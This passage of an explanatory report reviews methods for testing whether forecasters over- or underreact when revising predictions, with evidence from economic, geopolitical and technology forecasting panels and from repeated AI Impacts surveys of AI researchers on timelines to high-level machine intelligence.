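Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, introduced a regression that relates the group's error to its latest revision:

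*outcome − average forecast = a + b × revision of the average forecast + remainder*

If all forecasters were rational and shared the same full information, *b* would be zero, because their revisions would already reflect all available information. A positive *b* means that outcomes tend to land further in the direction of the revision than the revised forecast, so the group has underreacted, while a negative *b* means that it has overreacted.

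For inflation, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated *b* at 1.2. When the average forecast rose by one point, inflation was typically 1.2 points above the new forecast, so the group had made about 45% of the full 2.2-point adjustment. Across 13 variables in the survey, the average *b* was close to 0.7.

In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues then ran the regression on individual forecasters' revisions as well as on the group's. They used 22 series from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, a survey of about 40 large financial institutions. The table gives the coefficients for six of the Survey of Professional Forecasters series.

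| Variable | Average forecast | Individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Federal government consumption | −0.43 | −0.59 |

The group coefficient was positive in 17 of the 22 series and statistically significant at the 5% level in nine of those. The individual coefficient was negative in 14 series, significantly so in eight. For several variables, including nominal GDP, the group revised its forecasts too little while its members revised theirs too much. But individuals revised too little on unemployment and short-term interest rates, and their small positive coefficient for inflation could be due to chance.

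This is possible because the members see different evidence. Suppose 100 experts all expect 20% of large firms to hand a certain task to AI, and the true figure will be 30%. Each expert finds a different clue, such as a conversation with a client or a local survey. The clues average 30%, but each is so unreliable that an expert should move only a fifth of the way towards it. Each expert instead moves three tenths of the way.

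An expert whose clue points to 50% overreacts by raising the forecast from 20% to 29%, when the clue justified only 26%. But the average clue is 30%, so the average forecast rises only from 20% to 23%, which is seven points too low. Someone who could see all 100 clues would forecast close to 30%, because the clues' errors mostly cancel out. Each expert sees only their own clue and is cautious about it. In this example the regression would give about −0.33 for individuals and 2.3 for the group. If every expert had been rational, the average would have reached only 22%, and the group would have seemed even slower to react.

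Bordalo and colleagues attribute the individual overreaction to a tendency to overestimate the chance of whatever the latest news has made more likely. They estimate that forecasters respond to news about 50% more strongly than they should, the figure used in the example. Their data also suggest that forecasters attend to different news. In 74% of quarters, fewer than four fifths of the Survey of Professional Forecasters' members revised real GDP growth in the same direction.

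A slowly changing panel average is weak evidence of self-anchoring, which means staying closer to one's own earlier answer than the new evidence warrants. The members could each be making large revisions in response to different evidence, so measuring self-anchoring requires individual answers. Nordhaus's test also needs caution when the forecast is a group average, because a group whose members gradually learn the same facts will revise in the same direction several times in a row.

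Random error can also make the individual coefficients negative without any overreaction. If someone accidentally enters a forecast that is too high, the revision goes up and the error goes down. Bordalo and colleagues addressed this by comparing revisions of the forecast for one quarter with errors in the forecast for another, and the negative relationship remained. AI experts answer less familiar questions than professional GDP forecasters do, so random error would probably be a larger problem in their answers.

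Analysts also cannot assume that the figure of 1.2 applies to other panels. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* examines the survey's inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021 and concludes that forecasters' errors do not follow one fixed pattern. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Gradual change mostly produces weak evidence, such as one more firm automating a department. If AI experts behave the same way, their answers will change too much in ordinary years and too little in a year with decisive evidence.

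### Bias, information and noise

Forecasts can go wrong in ways that call for different remedies. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides the accuracy of a forecast into the three components in its title and illustrates them with the probability of two heads in two coin tosses.

Information is the part of a forecaster's variation that correlates with the outcome. If the task is to forecast whether a fair coin will land heads twice in a row, a forecaster who sees the first toss will answer 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These answers vary a good deal from game to game because the first toss affects the chance of two heads. Bias is error in a consistent direction. A forecaster who sees the first toss but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will answer 60% or 0%. Those answers average 30%, although two heads come up only 25% of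 the time.

Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that a coin lands heads twice, and hears the results of two tosses without realising that one is from a different coin. The forecaster answers 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The average answer is 25%, which is the true probability, so there is no bias. But the variance of the answers is 0.1875, and only 0.0625 of that moves with the outcome. The other 0.125, or two thirds, is noise.

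The full model replaces the coins with an unlimited supply of signals about an event. Let *Z* be the sum of all the relevant signals, so that the event happens if *Z* is above zero, and let *F* be the forecaster's reading of the signals they have seen. Then

*bias = mean of F − mean of Z*

*information = covariance of F and Z*

*noise = variance of F − covariance of F and Z*

The model also assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for them, and an analyst could no longer tell the components apart.

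Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to a four-year series of geopolitical tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training in probability, working in teams, and grouping the best performers together had each improved people's forecasts there. Each time, most of the improvement came from less noise, even with the training, which was meant to reduce bias.

When a panel member revises an answer, the change can include new information, a shift in bias, and the difference between the noise in the two answers. Only the new information is evidence about the world. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. It hardly reduces bias, and it doesn't combine knowledge scattered among the forecasters, which was the problem with the 100 experts whose average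 stopped at 23%.

To separate the components, analysts need forecasts and outcomes for many events. If a single event forecast at 70% doesn't happen, they can't tell whether the forecast was biased, noisy or unlucky. Satopää and colleagues say bias can't be estimated before any outcomes are known, because it is measured against how often such events really happen. Disagreement within the panel can be used to estimate only a minimum level of noise, since extreme disagreement requires some of the answers to be noisy.

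### Why a hundred experts count as far fewer

Averaging removes noise only to the extent that the experts' errors are independent. Experts on AI read about the same model releases, attend the same conferences and follow the same benchmarks, so many of their revisions have a common cause. If *r* is the typical correlation between two experts' revisions, a group of *n* experts is as informative about the average revision as

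*n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred experts count as about nine. With a correlation of 0.3, they count as about three, and a thousand experts would count as hardly more.

A shift in the average is weaker evidence of a trend when experts' revisions are positively correlated. Suppose individual revisions have a standard deviation of 10 points and the average forecast of 100 experts rises by 4 points. If the revisions were independent, the standard error of the average revision would be 1 point and the rise would look decisive. With a correlation of 0.3 between experts' revisions, the standard error is about 5.5 points, so one burst of shared news or excitement could easily produce the rise without any lasting trend.

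The tests described above also have to account for forecasts that move together. Augenblick and Rabin adjusted their standard errors because common information can make people revise their forecasts of the same event together. Bordalo and colleagues made a similar adjustment for forecasts from the same quarter. An AI panel with two waves provides only one interval to study. In the nine months between the two waves of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2040 question, all 264 participants lived through the same events. If they overreacted to those events together, a larger panel would have measured the overreaction more precisely but couldn't have shown whether they generally overreact. More waves, and questions on unrelated subjects, add more evidence about that than more experts do.

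### The deadline effect

Because the horizon of a fixed-event question shrinks, a forecaster can obey the martingale property exactly and still lower their answer in every wave of a panel. If an expert gives an event a steady 3% chance a year, the forecast with *T* years left before the deadline is

*1 − 0.97ᵀ*

This gives 37% with 15 years left and 26% with 10 years left, at the same yearly rate.

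The fall doesn't break the martingale rule, because the expert also allowed for the possibility that the event would happen. After one year without the event, the probability is 34.7%. If the event happens, the probability jumps to 100%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 0.97 × 34.7% + 0.03 × 100% = 36.7%, the original answer before rounding. Augenblick and Rabin give a similar example about a politician who will win an election unless they make a gaffe. An observer's confidence rises slightly with every day that passes without a gaffe, and would fall to zero if the politician made one.

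These tests can mislead an analyst who looks only at questions that are still open. In the five years without the event, the forecast falls from 37% to 26% and every revision is downward, so each one seems to predict the next. Total movement is only about 0.002, while uncertainty falls by about 0.039. Both tests would wrongly suggest that the forecaster is too slow to update. The analyst can avoid this error by keeping questions on which the event happened in the data, with a final probability of 100%. In this example, the event would happen within five years on about 14% of questions. A panel that asks a handful of questions about unprecedented events may have no questions on which the event happened.

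Analysts can also convert each answer into the yearly rate it implies. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an event by a fixed date at 37% with 15 years left and 30% with 10 years left. The implied rate has risen from 3.0% to 3.5% a year, so the expert now considers the event more likely in any given year, even though the lower overall probability looks like a decline in concern.

This conversion assumes that the rate is constant, and many experts expect the effects of AI to arrive faster as the technology improves. A better solution is to ask about two dates from the start. Suppose that at the beginning of 2026 an expert puts the chance of an event at 14.1% by the end of 2030 and 36.7% by the end of 2040. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2030, those answers already imply a new forecast for 2040:

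*(36.7 − 14.1) / (100 − 14.1) = 26.3%*

Another expert might also say 36.7% for 2040 but consider the event impossible before 2031. That expert would learn nothing from five years without the event, so the forecast should still be 36.7%. A second answer of 26% would therefore be a change of mind for this expert but not for the first.

Questions that ask for a date have a similar problem. An expert who believes there is a constant 3% chance of arrival each year will always put the median arrival date about 23 years ahead. That expert's median would be late 2048 in 2026 and, if nothing has happened by then, late 2053 in 2031, even though the expert's view has not changed. The martingale property applies to probabilities and mean forecasts, so a predictable drift in a median is not in itself a sign of irrationality.

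### Tests that can run before the outcome

For questions about gradual change, the most important practical difference between the tests is whether they need known outcomes.

| Test | Data on forecasts | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between successive revisions (Nordhaus) | At least three waves | Not needed |
| Movement against the fall in uncertainty (Augenblick and Rabin) | At least two waves, many separate questions | Not needed |
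| Errors against revisions (Coibion and Gorodnichenko; Bordalo and colleagues) | At least two waves | Needed |
| Bias, information and noise (Satopää and colleagues) | Many events; one forecast of each can be enough | Needed |

The two tests that need no outcomes can already be used on questions about 2040. The movement test also works when survey waves are far apart. If an expert changes their mind several times between two annual surveys, the panel does not record those changes, but the expected movement between the recorded answers still equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

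These tests check only whether a person's forecasts are consistent with one another. An expert who ignores all news and answers 20% every year passes the movement test, because the forecasts show no movement and no fall in uncertainty. An expert who watches the wrong evidence but updates on it correctly will also pass. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, some forecasters began at 60% when 50% was right and then updated perfectly. The movement test rejected only 6% of samples of 100 of these forecast sequences, barely more than the 5% it would reject by chance if the forecasters had made no mistake.

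Failing a test is more informative than passing one. Revisions that are predictable after allowing for noise and deadlines show that something is wrong with how the experts use evidence, but experts whose revisions are unpredictable may still share a mistaken picture of the world. For example, Kulveit and colleagues warn that rising prosperity could hide a loss of human influence. If all the experts mistook prosperity for continued influence, their revisions could still satisfy the martingale property for years, and neither of the tests available before 2040 would detect the error.

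## What long-running panels have recorded about slow change

No one can check forecasts about AI in 2040 yet. But economists, political scientists and engineers have been forecasting other slow changes for decades, and researchers can now compare many of those forecasts with what happened.

### Ten-year productivity forecasts

Growth in labour productivity, the output per hour of work, rarely changes pace, and a change is hard to see at the time. In the United States, productivity grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s. Growth slowed to about 1.5% in the 1970s and rose to nearly 3% in the late 1990s. Since 1992 the Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked its members how fast they expect productivity to grow over the next ten years. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, working paper 2004, journal version 2007) compares the panel's answers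 with the long-run forecasts of two government bodies.

| Forecast made in early | Survey of Professional Forecasters (mean) | Congressional Budget Office | Council of Economic Advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 1997 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1999 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 2000 | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 2001 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 2004 | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

Economists now date the acceleration to the middle of the 1990s. The panel's average was barely above its 1995 level in early 1999, then rose by 0.7 points in a year. The revision came four or five years after the change. Forecasters had been about as slow to recognize the slowdown in the 1970s. The Council of Economic Advisers put trend growth at 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Edge and colleagues estimate that economists needed about five years to recognize the slowdown's full size.

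Much of the delay in the 1990s came from the official statistics. In January 1997 the published figures put productivity growth in 1996 at 0.7%. Revisions raised that figure to 2.5% two years later and to 2.7% by 2000. The data available in early 1997 wrongly suggested that productivity was slowing down, so the panel's small cut that year was sensible. In late 1999 the government's statisticians overhauled the national accounts, which raised growth for past years, and the forecasts jumped a few months later. Panel members said the overhaul had raised their long-run growth forecasts by about 0.2 points on average, so part of the jump in 2000 may reflect a new way of measuring output.

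Productivity growth also swings a good deal from year to year, typically by about as much as the shifts in its trend. A forecaster who sees one strong year can't tell whether the trend has changed. Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule describes how the experts dealt with this:

*new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)*

The rule is a basic form of the Kalman filter, a standard method for separating a trend from noise. Using only the figures available at each date, it reproduced the panel's turning points, including the dips in 1997 and 2002. It also adjusts very slowly. If growth rose permanently by one point and every later figure were exact, its estimate would reflect 46% of the rise after five years and 71% after ten.

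Better statistics would have helped less than one might expect. With the revised data of 2004, the rule gives 1.7% for 1997, well above the 1.0% it gives with the data available at the time, but still only 1.9% for 2000. A forecaster could have reacted faster by giving each new figure more weight. With a weight of 0.219, which another economist had estimated, the estimate falls to 0.8% in 1997 and climbs to 3.2% by 2004.

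Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* follows the panel's median forecast of productivity growth through to 2026. The forecast stood at 1.5% from 1992 to 1998, while growth over the decade after each forecast turned out to be between 2.1% and 2.7%. By 2004 it had reached 2.5%, just as the boom was ending and growth was falling to 1.3%. The panel was several years late to recognize the acceleration, and it had been raising its forecast when the slowdown began. Kishor concludes that forecasters track the recent past closely and miss turning points. They didn't simply copy the latest figures, though. In February 1997 their forecast was about twice the published average for the previous ten years, which was only 0.7%.

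A lag of this kind can occur even when experts are rational and not too attached to their earlier answers. *Learning About the Long Run*, by Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, shows that forecasters who update correctly, but have to learn how the economy behaves over long periods, would make the same predictable errors that economists find with tests for underreaction. Individual economists also revised their estimates in steps. Robert Gordon, a specialist on productivity, put the trend at 1.85% in 1999, 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003.

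The 1990s closely resemble the current period of AI adoption, since a new technology was spreading through the economy while official statistics showed modest productivity growth. In the panel's first survey after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the ten-year forecast fell to 1.3%. It began to rise a year later and reached 1.8% in early 2026. Kishor suggests that the statistics could lag even more than in the 1990s if AI's effects appear first in services, where output is hard to measure. Productivity forecasters could eventually use a statistic to correct their errors, but a panel on human influence over companies and governments has no equivalent, so its members could remain wrong for longer than five years.

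### Nuclear weapons and borders

Long-range forecasts may be of little use when experts get no regular figures to correct them. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested this in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Participants gave the probability that various changes would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the researchers could not score the forecasts in full until 2022.

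In 1988, 13 people judged whether each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, might openly declare itself a nuclear power after a test explosion. Four of the 13 had worked on nuclear weapons or proliferation professionally. In 1997, 34 people answered the same question about a slightly different list of 21. They also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions, such as a change to the border between Russia and Ukraine. Eleven of the 1997 participants counted as proliferation experts and nine as border experts, because they had written articles or analyses on the topic. The rest were well-educated generalists.

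Tetlock and colleagues graded each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
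| Nuclear status: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate forecast gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries that changed. This forecast is a demanding benchmark because nobody could have known that share in advance. The proliferation experts matched it at five years and beat it easily at longer horizons. Over 25 years they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, both groups beat the base rate, but expertise made no difference. The results are much the same under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

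When proliferation experts gave a danger a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected the opposite, that specialists would exaggerate the dangers that make their own field important.

This evidence is limited despite the number of forecasts. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so much of the experts' advantage comes from three countries. Forecasters gave probabilities in steps of ten points, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose topics on which forecasters had a fair chance. However, they report that the experts kept their advantage even on the three countries that acquired the bomb, which makes it less likely that the advantage came only from dismissing obvious non-candidates such as Sweden.

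They offer one explanation for the difference between the topics. Specialists understand well the technical steps a country must take to build a bomb, but political science has no comparably firm account of what makes a border move. A gradual loss of human influence to AI looks more like the border questions, because there is no agreed list of the steps that lead to it.

The variables were also "slow-motion" in that between 5% and 25% of the cases had to change over 25 years, but each change was a discrete event with a date, such as a nuclear test. Where the change is one of degree, such as a decline in democracy, even the outcome may have to come from expert ratings.

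Nobody in this study revised a forecast in a later year, so it can't show whether revisions lead or lag. The proliferation experts did show some foresight, separating likely from unlikely cases up to 25 years ahead. The study also shows a problem with reading revisions as changes of mind. If the risk is steady, a 10% chance within five years implies a 41% chance within 25. Most people who started at 10% or more gave lower long-range estimates than this arithmetic requires, perhaps because they stayed too close to their first estimate.

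Suppose an expert puts a risk at 10% over the next five years and 20% over the next 25. A panel then asks the expert about one fixed date, first 25 years before it and again five years before it. If the expert judges the same way both times, the answer falls from 20% to 10%. An analyst who converts these answers into yearly rates will find a rise from 0.9% to 2.1%, and may report that the expert has become much more worried, even though the expert's view of the risk never changed. Asking about several dates in every wave would reveal this habit at the start.

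A participant's general outlook mattered more at longer horizons. In 1997 participants also estimated the chance of nuclear war within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher estimates, and the correlation strengthened from 0.55 at 10 years to 0.77 at 100. Experience since then favours the optimists only because no nuclear war has happened. For the first ten years, proliferation experts gave an average estimate of 5% and non-experts 13%. If a nuclear war had broken out in that decade, the experts would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. AI experts who dismissed an unprecedented catastrophe would likewise score worse if it happened.

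### Japan's technology surveys

The Japanese government has repeated its forecasting survey about every five years since 1971. Each edition lists hundreds of possible developments in science and technology, and experts estimate in two rounds when each one will happen. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes how the first five editions turned out. Those editions grew from 644 topics in 1971 to 1,149 in 1992, and each had about 1,300 to 2,500 respondents.

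In 2009, expert panels working on the ninth survey classed each of the old topics as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. They judged that about 70% had come true at least in part. That figure relies heavily on the "partly realised" class, which included topics where only some of the content had come true and topics that had come true from some points of view but not others. In 1992, for instance, experts had expected AI that imitates the brain's thought processes by 2017, and the 2009 panels already counted this as partly realised.

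The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results for each edition about 20 years later. The share of topics fully realised fell from 28% for the first survey to 10% for the fifth, while the share partly realised rose from 36% to 58%. Later experts may have been more optimistic, but Yokoo notes that later editions also included more basic science, which may have made full success rarer. Such shares also depend on which topics are checked. When NISTEP, the government institute that runs the surveys, first reviewed the 1971 edition, it selected only 530 of the 644 topics.

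The assessors often couldn't say exactly when a development had arrived, so they did not compare expected with actual years. The series therefore has no average for how early or late its forecasts were. Topics repeated from one edition to the next give some idea of how the expected dates moved, although the topics' wording sometimes changed.

| Survey | Expected year of preventing the spread of cancer in the body | Expected year of traffic control across cities |
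|---|---|---|
| 1971 | – | 1983 |
| 1977 | 1993 | 1996 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 1997 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 1998 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 2003 |

In each survey, experts expected the cancer treatment in about 15 to 20 years. By the ninth survey, they expected the technique in 2023 and its general use in 2032. A median date also recedes in this way when experts see the same small chance of success every year, so the pattern does not prove that they failed to learn from earlier errors. Repeated topics also make the experts look less accurate, because organisers have less reason to ask again about something that has clearly happened.

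Cancer has two dates in some years because the organisers had put the same topic in both the medicine and the life science sections, whose answers differed by three or four years. Between 1982 and 1987, the dates moved by only two or three years, a shift that a change in who answered could have produced. Feedback within a single edition can also move dates by that much. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that asking the question a second time moved the expected date two or three years later for around a fifth of the topics.

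Experts also missed progress that came early. In the sixth survey, they expected scientists to clone livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015. Researchers announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had filled in the questionnaire. Yokoo attributes this failure partly to the median, which hides the minority who see a breakthrough coming. Cloning was an extreme case of a common error. By the 20-year check, 20 to 30% of the topics that experts had expected to come true later had already done so at least in part. In the fifth survey's life science section, so had 29 of the 46 topics that experts had dated later than 2010.

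The revisions thus followed events in some fields, while in others experts announced progress decades too soon. Technology can also make a survey question obsolete. In 1992, experts expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, to connect almost every country by 2004. It never did, because other technology was used instead. About 30% of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys failed for this reason. A panel on AI could have the same problem. If it asks when companies will appoint AI systems as directors, the answer may remain "never" even as human directors come to approve whatever an AI system recommends. Questions about what people can still decide would stay relevant longer than questions about a particular device or job title.

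### The Waterloo tournament

The Japanese surveys show how dates moved between editions, but Yokoo's account doesn't follow individual experts. A tournament run by the University of Waterloo in Canada brought participants back every spring from 2022 to 2024. *The tournament*, a page on the Futurescape project's website, explains the design. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast four indicators one, two and 20 years ahead: atmospheric carbon dioxide, global infant mortality, the US poverty rate and the number of armed conflicts in which no state takes part. Participants first answered alone, then read the forecasts and reasons of a few teammates and could change their answers. From the second year, they also learned how accurate they had been compared with everyone else.

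In *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare*, Chen (2023) analysed the first-year answers of 518 members of the public on three of these indicators. Their average one-year forecasts were too high for carbon dioxide (422 parts per million against an outcome of 418) and poverty (12.3% against 11.6%), and too low for conflicts (79 against 83). Many of the carbon dioxide forecasts were exactly 420 or 425, and Chen suspects that people took these numbers from the labels on the graph of past data. If so, a panel that redraws its graphs between waves could shift the answers by accident.

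Very few people changed their minds after reading their teammates' views. The teammates were fictional, and Chen adapted their answers from those of real experts so that some participants saw similar views and others saw diverse ones. Participants revised 9.7% of their forecasts when shown similar views and 6.7% when shown diverse ones. Changing a forecast had no clear relationship with accuracy. In *Utilizing Correlational Analysis to Identify Traits of Successful Forecasters*, Liu, Clark and colleagues (2023) also found no clear relationship for any of the four indicators, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.01. They note that a relationship would have been hard to detect because so few people revised anything.

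Superforecasters may update their forecasts more often than subject experts. Lau (2022), in *Does participation in forecasting tournaments PROMOTE intellectual humility?*, compared 24 superforecasters with 19 experts on the same indicators and found an average update frequency of 0.315 for the superforecasters and 0.111 for the experts. With so few people, the difference was not statistically significant.

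The results over all three years are more favourable to revision. *Predicting progress* reports on 520 participants and finds that people who recognised the limits of their knowledge forecast more accurately, especially on volatile indicators. They also updated more often and judged their own uncertainty better. Seeing a diverse set of other people's forecasts again did not improve accuracy. These findings are compatible with the first-year results, because Chen and Liu's team measured changes people made in a single sitting, after reading new opinions but no new data. A habit of updating over several years could still help, although it may simply be common among careful forecasters.

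None of these analyses establishes whether the yearly revisions led or lagged the indicators, and with three waves, each person could revise between years only twice. The question is also harder to answer because participants forecast the year after the latest published figure, and for poverty and infant mortality that year had already ended when they first answered. A later revision could therefore follow the publication of a figure for a past year, even if nothing had changed since.

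The tournament's format would suit an AI panel, but its subjects do not include technology. Its indicators change slowly and have public data, and its participants return every year. Futurescape's *The journey* lists technology among eight areas that the organisers considered, with robot density as a possible indicator, but the experts who ranked the areas chose four others. The 20-year forecasts from 2022 are the most similar to a question about AI in 2040, and their outcomes will not be known until the early 2040s.

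## AI surveys repeated with new respondents

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field. The questions were almost identical each time, but most respondents were new, unlike in the Waterloo tournament. These surveys are therefore repeated cross-sections.

### Three surveys of machine-learning authors

In 2016 and 2022 the organisers wrote to recent authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses from about 4,271 people, a rate of 17%. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, added three conferences and a journal. They reached 18,459 working e-mail addresses, offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses (15%).

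Two of the questions are about when machines will outperform human workers. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" when machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

Each respondent supplies three points, such as a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 years and 90% within 80 years. The organisers fit a smooth curve to each respondent's points, average the curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. People often call this year the median forecast, but it may differ from the date the median respondent would give.

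| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to the survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| High-level machine intelligence: 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| High-level machine intelligence: 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers to this question | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Full automation of labour: 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour: 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
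| Answers to this question | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. AI Impacts described the timeline as "about eight years shorter" because the date had been 45 years away in 2016 and was 37 years away in 2022, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. The organisers first gave the 2022 date as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after small changes to their code and data cleaning, a correction as large as the whole change since 2016.

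The date then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the second and third surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. The changes look smaller when expressed as probabilities. In 2022 the average curve for high-level machine intelligence reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% for 2047, the year by which the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance. The average probability for 2047 therefore rose by roughly 17 points, or by less if the 2022 curve lay above the straight line, as curves of this kind usually do. The same calculation for full automation of labour also gives 33%, for 2116. The 48-year shift can thus represent about as much change of opinion as the 13-year shift, because the curve for full automation is much flatter.

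Nearer dates moved much less. For the 32 tasks included in both surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. Researchers expected most of the tasks within about a decade, so those dates could not move as much earlier.

### How much could come from the wider sample

The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the previous one and drew them from six venues instead of two, so the shift in answers could reflect a change in who was surveyed. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the full sample and found very similar opinions where they checked, so the new venues probably explain little of the shift.

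The researchers who publish at NeurIPS and ICML also change from year to year. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half of them had not yet entered it in 2016. But Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between forecasts of high-level machine intelligence and either time in the field or citation counts. Respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia, however, gave a date 11 years earlier than everyone else. If their share of the sample had risen by 20 percentage points, the average would have moved by only about two years.

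These checks can't rule out a change in who chose to reply. About 85% of the people contacted in 2023 did not reply, and researchers impressed by ChatGPT may have been more willing to answer a survey about AI. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague to limit this problem, and found no sign of response bias large enough to affect the results much. A rough calculation also suggests that a change in who replied can't explain the whole shift. If one group of researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 70% chance by 2047 and the rest gave it 20%, the first group would have to grow from 26% to 60% of respondents to raise the average from 33% to 50% without anyone changing their mind.

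Some of the other answers barely changed, which would be surprising if the respondents had been very different. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. Answers about risk were less consistent. The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%. On a more direct question about AI causing human extinction or similar disempowerment, the mean was about 16% in both years. The fall on the first question may reflect the new sample, or different people may have answered the two questions, since only 149 respondents answered the second one in 2022.

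Most of the 13-year change probably came from a real shift in researchers' opinions, with a few years at most from the change of sample. Prediction markets and models based on computing power moved in the same direction. Researchers seem to have recognized the progress late. Language models had been improving quickly since at least 2018, yet the survey forecasts barely changed until a product reached the public. Economists forecasting productivity in the 1990s were similarly late, although poor statistics could explain part of their delay.

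### Two ways of asking for a date

The organisers randomly assign respondents to one of two ways of asking for dates. Half state how likely high-level machine intelligence is within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half state how many years it will be until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. People who are asked for probabilities imply much later dates, although the two versions should produce the same curve. Grace (2022) reported this gap in a first look at the 2022 survey data, and Grace and colleagues found it again in 2023.

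| Years until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2022 | 2023 | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the year at a given probability | 29 (2051) | 17 (2040) | 11 years earlier |
| Asked for the probability by a given year | 46 (2068) | 34 (2057) | 11 years earlier |

The two versions produced dates 17 years apart in both surveys, a larger difference than the 11-year shift between 2022 and 2023. The choice of version did not cause that shift, because the organisers used both versions in both years and the date moved 11 years earlier in each version.

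This is stronger evidence than the comparison Grace and colleagues make, in which the forecast dates differ by only two years. They see it as a sign of a substantial shift that even the 34 years in the later version for 2023 is shorter than the combined figure of 37 years for 2022. Counted from the year of each survey, those figures give 2057 and 2059.

Changing the question version between surveys could have exaggerated or reversed the reported trend. If the organisers had asked only for probabilities in 2022 and only for years in 2023, the forecast date would have moved from 2068 to 2040. If they had asked only for years in 2022 and only for probabilities in 2023, it would have moved from 2051 to 2057, and researchers would have seemed more doubtful after ChatGPT than before it.

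Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the same effect in a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors. They report that people asked to give years had timelines 57% shorter, but their estimate is a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to about 43%. That is between the 37% found in the 2022 survey and the 50% found in 2023. Nobody has established why the effect occurs or which version of the question gives more accurate answers. One possible reason for the effect is that asking when the probability will reach 90% implies that it will.

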